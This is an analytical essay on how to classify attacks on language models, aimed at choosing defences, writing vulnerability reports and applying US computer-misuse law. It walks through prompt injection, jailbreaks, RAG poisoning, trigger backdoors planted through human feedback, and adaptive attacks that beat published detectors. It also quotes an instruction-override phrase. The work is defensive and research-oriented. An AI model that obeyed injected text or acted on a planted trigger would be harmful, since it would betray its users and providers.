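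The payload questions still don't cover a backdoor that makes a model produce nonsense, because it doesn't give the model instructions or false information, or remove its refusals. Adding a fourth value for this case, such as "disrupts", would leave the other entries unchanged, much as adding privacy did in 2011.

Deciding when to stop adding properties is harder. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions with two values each, which allows 2⁹ = 512 combinations. One dimension is whether the whole instruction is in one place. In one of the paper's six public cases, the whole malicious instruction is in a spreadsheet cell that a command-line assistant reads.

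Together, the six cases include both values of every dimension, and they show that the dimensions can describe real attacks. They give only limited support for using all nine dimensions, because they were selected for their differences and cover at most six of the 512 possible combinations.

The dimensions may not be independent either. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) classifies attacks along three dimensions, which it calls "orthogonal but not independent": how an attack arrives, what form it takes, and whether it happens once, persists or spreads. For example, an instruction planted in a coding assistant's configuration file may also persist because the assistant keeps reading that file. When one dimension nearly determines another, recording both adds work but little information.

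Damianakis and Psounis prefer to classify attacks only by how the injected text is constructed, because an attacker can change the topic, the channel and much of the wording while keeping the same construction. They compared 44 earlier taxonomies and label schemes and found that most of them organised attacks by something else or mixed several principles. Of the 1,488 categories in those schemes, 709 were unrelated to construction.

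This is a good argument against mixing properties in one list of categories, but a weaker one against recording several properties separately. Damianakis and Psounis themselves record delivery information for each attack, outside the taxonomy. They also examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents and concluded that in many of them the decisive trick was how the text was delivered or displayed. Someone studying those incidents would need to know the access point as well as the construction.

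### An attack as a list of steps

An attack that uses several access points at different times can be described as a series of steps. Brodt and colleagues divide attacks on applications into seven stages, starting with injection and jailbreaking. The attack may then gather information about the system, persist in memory or a document collection, receive further commands, spread to other systems and carry out its final purpose. They report that at least 15 documented attacks on production systems passed through four or more stages, although their abstract gives the number as 21.

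They offer the sequence as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", and say that attackers can skip or merge stages. Even so, it is too narrow to cover all four cases. It covers only attacks that act through a model's input while the model is in use, so it has no stage for planting a trigger during training. It also places the poisoning of a retrieval collection after the initial injection, whereas PoisonedRAG starts by planting a passage in the collection.

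A more general record would let any kind of step come first and state who acted, where, and what changed. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits for a system to retrieve it, and then uses the agent's resulting behaviour to gain more access. No single label covers that sequence, but the record could set it out in four lines.

Rando and Tramèr's attack on human feedback is a good test of this way of describing attacks. The table covers planting the backdoor and a plausible later use of it. The researchers played every role in their experiment, so the last row describes what an attacker could do with the backdoor.

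| Step | Who acts | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An annotator | Training data | Includes a secret string in some harmful prompts and marks the harmful answers to them as better |
| 2 | The provider, unaware of the string | Weights | Trains the reward model and then the language model, which learns to comply when the string appears |
| 3 | Anyone who knows the string | Prompt | Adds it to a forbidden request and gets an answer |
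| 4 | The same person | Outside the system | Uses the answer, perhaps to hurt someone |

The payload defeats refusals. The attack harms the provider at step 3, when the model breaks its rules, and may harm outsiders at step 4. Of the usual names, "poisoning" describes step 1, "jailbreak" step 3, and "backdoor" the connection between them. The attack involves no prompt injection, because the person at step 3 is the user and doesn't need to override anyone else's instructions.

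Fendley and colleagues specify a poisoning attack with four fields that make step 1 more precise: the examples the attacker selects, the trigger, the behaviour the attacker wants, and how the attack reaches the victim. In this case, the selected examples are harmful prompts, the trigger is a fixed string, and the wanted behaviour is compliance with harmful requests in general. They would call this behaviour a "meta-task" because it is defined by a property of the answer rather than by particular words. The attack reaches the victim as data poisoning, since the provider does its own training.

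They also list six measures of an attack, including how much data it needs, whether the model still behaves normally without the trigger, whether the backdoor survives further training, and whether a human reader would consider the altered examples correctly labelled. Here a reader would not, because the annotator has marked a harmful answer as better than a safe one. A provider might therefore notice the attack if it rechecked a large enough sample of its annotators' choices.

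Fendley and colleagues note that the trigger used in training and the one used later don't have to match. An attacker can put a trigger in the training data to influence what the model learns, then use ordinary inputs. Steps 1 and 3 therefore need separate entries for the string. In the 2024 competition, one team broke a poisoned model with an unrelated string, so step 3 for that attack would contain a string that nobody had planted.

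The same format resolves the disagreement over whether the access point in harmful fine-tuning is data or weights. It lists the customer's upload, the provider's training job and the later forbidden request on separate lines, so nobody has to choose one.

For the nonsense backdoor, an innocent person carries out step 3 by happening to use the rare phrase, and that user becomes the harmed party. For an adversarial suffix, the record starts with a search, often on the weights of a different model, and includes no step in the suspect model's training. An investigator who has only a transcript could fill in step 3 for either a planted trigger or a suffix, but often couldn't tell which steps came before it. Leaving those earlier steps blank is more accurate than guessing "jailbreak" or "backdoor".

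The preparations for an attack can go back indefinitely, so a reasonable rule is to include a step only if it changes the system, gives someone new access to it or causes harm. This rule includes the search for an adversarial suffix, because the search gives the attacker a working string, but excludes reading papers about suffixes.

### Objections to recording more

Coders are more likely to disagree somewhere in a longer record. If two people agree on each field 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all nine fields only 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of the time. Similarly, when a second model recoded attacks for *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, agreement fell from 94.5% on the target alone to 80.5% on the target and technique together.

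But full agreement is a harsh standard for a long record. Two coders who disagree about one field out of nine still agree on the other eight, and anyone can see where they differ, whereas coders who disagree about a single label may agree on nothing. In the recoding just mentioned, the two models disagreed about technique in about 15% of the cases where they agreed on the target (1 − 80.5/94.5), which a combined figure alone would not have shown.

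Some fields should also be easier to code than others. Coders can usually establish whether an attacker changed a web page or typed a prompt, but they have to judge whether a message persuades or disguises. This is only an expectation, because nobody has measured how well independent coders agree on the 12 cells or the list of steps.

Damianakis and Psounis do have figures for a scheme with multiple labels. They compared a language model's labels with a human's on 300 attacks, using F1, a score that falls when a coder adds labels the other didn't choose or misses ones the other did:

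F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the labels both chose, FP those only the model chose, and FN those only the human chose. The score was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 finer techniques. The results are encouraging, but the human was the paper's first author, who knows the scheme better than any outsider would. They show that a model can apply the scheme as its designer does, but are weaker evidence that two people new to the scheme would agree.

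Another objection is that the harmed party may be unknown, or there may be several. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* lists five types of victim for attacks that insert advertisements or propaganda into a model's answers. These victims include the people who read the answers, the companies that serve the model and the platforms that distribute models or resell access. Published experiments often have no victim, because the researchers attack a system they built.

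A record can list several victims for one attack, which is difficult in a grid that allows only one cell per attack. It can also mark the harmed party as unknown, or list the harm an attacker intended separately from the harm that occurred. For an experiment, the harmed party would be whoever the attack would harm in the situation the researchers describe. An incomplete record can still be useful, because the access point is often known even when the victim is not.

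Listing every victim makes the harmed-party field less informative, because nearly every attack harms the provider if damage to its reputation counts. The grid's rule of counting only direct damage helps, but it leaves borderline cases. Someone who tries the grandmother story out of curiosity and tells nobody may have hurt no one, although the model has broken the provider's rules. For such a jailbreak, asking whose rule it broke is more useful than asking who it harmed.

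The harmed-party field is worth keeping despite these difficulties, because the person who could prevent an attack is often not the one it harms. Barreno and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and they treated the filter's defender as a single player. In a language model application, the deploying company may control the document collection while the user acts on a false answer. If a record lists only the attacker's access, readers can't tell that these are different parties.

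A dimensional scheme can keep short names such as "jailbreak", which are easier to use in conversation than a table of steps. Barreno and colleagues gave their combinations nicknames such as "the rogue filter" and "the shifty spammer", and used the axes to define each one precisely.

Their paper also shows how easily names become inconsistent when nobody checks them against a definition. In one attack, a spammer forges someone's address and floods that person's inbox with replies. They call this attack "the mistaken identity" in the text and "the unwanted reply" in the summary table. A reader can tell that the two names refer to the same attack because both have the same position on the axes, exploratory and aimed at availability.

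## What the classification changes in practice

People name an attack to help them choose a defence, build a detector, file a vulnerability report or decide whether someone broke the law. Each task depends on a different property of the attack, and the usual names often leave out the property needed for the task.

### Choosing a defence

Defenders have two other main measures besides refusal training, training to separate instructions from data, and screening of training data. They can limit an agent's permissions, which reduces what it can do when it obeys the wrong person. They can also keep a record of where each document or training example came from, called its provenance.

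Hashemi Natanzi and Tang match such measures to the attacker's access. Against an attacker who controls outside content, for example, they list provenance labels, approved sources, filtering at retrieval and minimal permissions. The table matches measures to both the attacker's access and what the attacker's text does to the model. Its matches are inferences from the experiments described earlier.

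| Attack | Most useful measure | A measure that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement planted in a document collection | Provenance of documents | Separating instructions from data, because the text gives no instruction |
| Planted order to forward someone's email | Limits on permissions | Refusal training, because forwarding email is normally allowed |
| Outsider's web page that carries a jailbreak | Separating instructions from data, backed by refusal training | Limits on permissions, if the harm is in the answer itself |
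| User's own file that carries a jailbreak | Refusal training and checks on the answer | Provenance of documents, because the attacker chose the file |
| Customer's fine-tuning that removes refusals | Screening the data and testing the tuned model | Earlier refusal training, because the tuning undoes it |
| Trigger planted in training data | Provenance and screening of the data | Tests that don't include the trigger |
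| Adversarial suffix | Refusal training and checks on the answer | Screening training data, because nobody planted the suffix |

A defence that is well matched to an attack can still fail. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers usually test such defences with a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated search, but Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power.

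| Defence | How it works | Tested on | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Injections | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Injections | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Injections | 100% |
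| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Flag attacks with a separate detector | Injections | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Flags attacks with a separate detector | Injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret task | Injections | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Injections | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

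The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which it performed instead of its assigned task. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them.

One automated method, which trained a model by trial and error to write better attacks, beat defences against both jailbreaks and injections. The type of attack a defence was built for is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up. In an online competition, more than 500 people collectively succeeded on all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded on 69%.

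These results probably overstate what a typical attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. When they attacked the detectors, their search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending one email to someone's assistant wouldn't get. But an attacker needs only one gap, and Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security because a motivated attacker will keep looking for the rest.

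Newer models can still be jailbroken. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours (CNAS, 2026). It adds that developers who defend against such attacks often block harmless requests too, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

#### After the model has obeyed

The difference between a jailbreak and an injection matters most once the attack has succeeded. An injected command can do only what the application can do, and the developer can restrict that in advance. When a jailbroken chatbot writes dangerous instructions, the answer itself is the harm, so restricting the application's permissions doesn't prevent it. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguish publicly harmful content from harm to a particular user.

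The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supports restricting permissions. In its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, technical director David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they may never fully repair a language model, because it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and suggests not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

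The post proposes that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to its owner's mailbox until it had finished. The system would only have to record who wrote the email, without judging whether it is an attack.

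Meta published a related rule in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Willison praised the rule but then pointed out that an agent with only the first and third properties could still do harm. A Meta researcher replied that the second property covers any system that matters, and Meta changed its label for the permitted combinations from "safe" to "lower risk".

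A defender who chooses a defense by the attack's category can carefully limit an agent's permissions and still miss the attack. NIST files PoisonedRAG under indirect prompt injection, for which both Meta and the NCSC post recommend restricting the agent. Suppose an investment firm has an assistant that reads the web and the firm's private holdings but cannot trade or send messages, so it satisfies the Rule of Two. An attacker plants a false report that a company is facing bankruptcy, the assistant repeats it, and an analyst sells the shares. The limit fails because the analyst can trade even though the assistant cannot. Showing the analyst the claim's source would be more useful, although that also fails if the attacker gets the claim onto a site the firm trusts.

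### Why Meta dropped its "injection" label

A detector is usually a small model that reads text entering or leaving the main model. Meta's first detector labeled text as benign, injection or jailbreak. According to Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the injection label was for text containing instructions that seemed out of place, such as a request on a web page to recommend one product over all others. The jailbreak label was for explicit attempts to override a model's system prompt or training.

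The two labels let developers check third-party text more strictly than users' messages. Meta advised checking users' messages only for jailbreaks, since users are entitled to give many kinds of instructions. Third-party text shouldn't contain instructions, so Meta advised checking it for both jailbreaks and injections. Meta acknowledged that injections often use a jailbreaking technique, in which case the detector labelled them as jailbreaks. The label therefore didn't show whether an attack came from the user or a third party, but developers already knew the source of each text and used it to decide which labels to check for.

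The second version of Meta's Prompt Guard has only two classes, benign and malicious. Meta explains in the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, that it found the aim of the injection label "too broad to be useful". It calls the change a simplification in the documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*.

Meta doesn't elaborate, but the first version's example suggests a reason. A request to recommend a product is ordinary in a user's message but suspicious on a web page. The detector receives only the text, without the access point it came through, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

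The new "malicious" class avoids this problem by covering less. Text counts as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, even if it is harmless or unlikely to work. A detector can identify such text from the words alone. Taken literally, though, the definition excludes the product recommendation, the grandmother story and the false claim about OpenAI's chief executive, because none of them explicitly tries to override instructions. Meta still describes the detector as covering both injections and jailbreaks, so a developer who relied on that description could expect it to catch more than the definition covers.

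In Meta's tests, the larger of the second version's two models caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, up from 21.2% for the first version, with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless prompts raised a false alarm. Meta credits a change in how it trained the detector, so the improvement isn't evidence that dropping the label helped. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injections against agents, the share of attacks prevented rose from 67.6% to 81.2%, at a setting that made the agent 3% less useful.

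The AgentDojo result is much better than that of Nasr and colleagues, who got more than 90% of attacks past PromptGuard. The most likely explanation is that their attacks adapted to the detector. Nasr and colleagues also found that many successful injections looked like routine office text and showed no clear sign of overriding the user. A detector that sees such text out of context can't easily flag it without also flagging a lot of genuine office text. They still consider detectors worth having, because detectors are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

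Relying on typical attack wording also causes false alarms. *InjecGuard* (Li, 2024) reports that the accuracy of leading detectors fell to about 60%, not far above guessing, on 339 harmless texts containing words common in injections. These detectors are from 2024, and Meta says the second version of its detector raises fewer false alarms on unfamiliar text.

A detector can also identify a technique correctly and still not show who is attacking whom. Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, relays a finding from researchers at the security company Tracebit, who placed injected text next to passwords and keys stored on Amazon's cloud. When an AI hacking agent read the text, which contained an instruction to do something its safety training forbids, the agent often shut down. This is a prompt injection by any definition in use, but the owner of the passwords planted it, and it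 stops an intruder. It also works only if the model refuses, unlike a jailbreak on a web page, which requires the model to comply.

### Vulnerability reports

Security teams record individual flaws in public databases and link each one to an entry in a catalogue of common weaknesses. The entry for prompt injection, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, dates from November 2024. It describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directions. MITRE lists "prompt injection" only as an alternative term, and notes that the term refers to the attack, whichever weakness made it possible.

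Whether an attack belongs under this entry therefore depends on whether it works by confusing the model about who is speaking. The translation app fits well. A jailbreak of a chatbot with no system prompt doesn't, since there are no developer's directions for the model to confuse with other text. A false document in a RAG collection doesn't fit either if the model correctly treats it as evidence but is misled by it. Harmful fine-tuning is also excluded, because the customer can change the model's behavior without this confusion.

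The classification of indirect injection is less clear. MITRE warns in the entry's description that outside sources such as Wikipedia may be malicious when an application retrieves them. But its advice on using the entry says that a different one may be needed when the main problem is jailbreaking or trusting a third-party source, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Two analysts could reasonably classify the same poisoned web page under different entries.

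In summer 2026, one public database listed 19 flaws under this number (GCVE's *CWE-1427*). The newest was in a set of Amazon tools for building agents, where an injection could bypass the consent step before the agent runs a command. Another was in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, where an attacker could use injection to extract the contents of a private issue. Both records name the affected versions, so customers know which update they need. A jailbreak that exploits a model's general tendency to help can't be traced to such an obvious faulty part.

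The name also doesn't indicate how severe an attack is. MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual". It contrasts a model that produces a racial slur with one connected to a program that runs code, where the attacker may be able to run code too. The attacker's wording could be much the same in both cases. To decide what to repair first, a team needs to know what the application can do and whom it would harm.

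MITRE and the NCSC give different advice about filtering user input, but both can be right because they have different applications in mind. MITRE rates cleaning up input as highly effective, while the NCSC's David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. MITRE's example is a program that expects two catalogue numbers and puts them into a prompt. The developer can reject anything that isn't a number in the right format, so no injected sentence will get through. An email assistant has to accept ordinary prose, so it has no such format to check.

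David C's larger objection is to the comparison with SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, and a developer who believes the comparison may wait for a similar fix. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and David C fears that companies will repeat this mistake with language models. David C advises treating injection as a risk that remains after every fix, and watching for failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

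### US computer-misuse law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984. One provision covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed the access they have, and so obtain information. Another covers damage, and part of it doesn't depend on access. That part applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and intentionally causes damage to a computer.

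The Supreme Court narrowed the first provision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a police database for information to sell. The court held that people who are allowed to use a system exceed their access only by entering areas closed to them, such as particular files or databases. Using the system for a forbidden purpose doesn't count. The court described the question as whether a gate is up or down.

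In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar argue that there is a reasonable case that both direct and indirect prompt injection violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), even when researchers do it in good faith to test a system. They add that narrower readings are possible. The answer depends largely on what counts as a separate "area" inside a language model, which has no folders for a user to enter. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but it could change that policy at any time, and the policy does not stop companies from suing.

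Legal scholars use "prompt injection" broadly enough to include jailbreaks. Albert and colleagues' standard example is a user who tells a model to ignore its instructions and explain how to make a bomb. Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that prompt injection is illegal, but the examples are of users getting forbidden content from a chatbot, including by adding an adversarial suffix. Someone who wanted to know whether planting instructions on a web page is a crime could easily mistake this argument for an answer, although it concerns a different access point.

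Kilovaty argues that a model's content restrictions are a gate made of code, that a user who deliberately gets around them has passed through that gate, and that newly generated text counts as information obtained. The main difficulty, which Kilovaty also raises, is the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that bypassing code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". The results of Nasr and colleagues make many of these restrictions look more like speed bumps. Safety training also fits the court's examples poorly, because it creates a strong tendency in the model rather than locking a particular area.

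Kilovaty supports the argument by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, which Kerr considers illegal. David C rejects this comparison for engineering purposes, and the objection carries some weight in law too. If a model has no boundary between instructions and data, it is harder to say which gate the attacker passed. The analogy works better for an injection that reaches a private database, because the database has its own access rules.

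Indirect injection raises a further problem because the attacker may never touch the victim's computer. The attacker publishes a page, and an assistant authorised to read its owner's files fetches the page and follows the instructions on it. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* concludes that, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, such an attack can succeed without anybody exceeding their authorised access. Albert and colleagues' view that indirect injection may be illegal is still tenable, partly because of the damage provision. That provision lists "information" as well as "command", so it could apply even if an English sentence doesn't count as a command. A prosecutor would still have to prove damage and intent.

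The legal analysis of poisoning is older and even less settled. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), which Siva Kumar co-wrote, found that a poisoning attack could plausibly violate the act. The analysis was less clear for systems that learn from open interaction, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the public's messages, because the attacker contributes data in the way the company invited. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), by Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, called how the act applies to attacks on machine learning complex and confusing. Both papers came before *Van Buren*, when appeals courts still disagreed about whether breaking a contract could count as exceeding access.

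*Van Buren* probably makes the access provision harder to use against several of the attacks described earlier. An annotator who plants a trigger resembles the police officer, since both abuse a system they have permission to use. A customer who fine-tunes away a model's refusals has paid for access and uploads the examples through the intended channel. This breaks the provider's terms, but after *Van Buren* that is not enough to violate the provision. Someone who adds a false passage to a public encyclopedia is also using access that is open to everyone. An intruder who breaks into a company's private collection to plant the same passage is in a much worse legal position, even though the passage and the wrong answer are the same.

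Victims may also have civil claims. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a July 2026 note for businesses by Bush and Gray, warns of trade secret, employment and litigation risks from instructions injected into documents, emails and résumés. A trade secret claim requires that somebody has taken a secret. An injected instruction that makes an assistant send out confidential files could lead to such a claim, but a false answer about who runs OpenAI could not, even if the same web page caused both.
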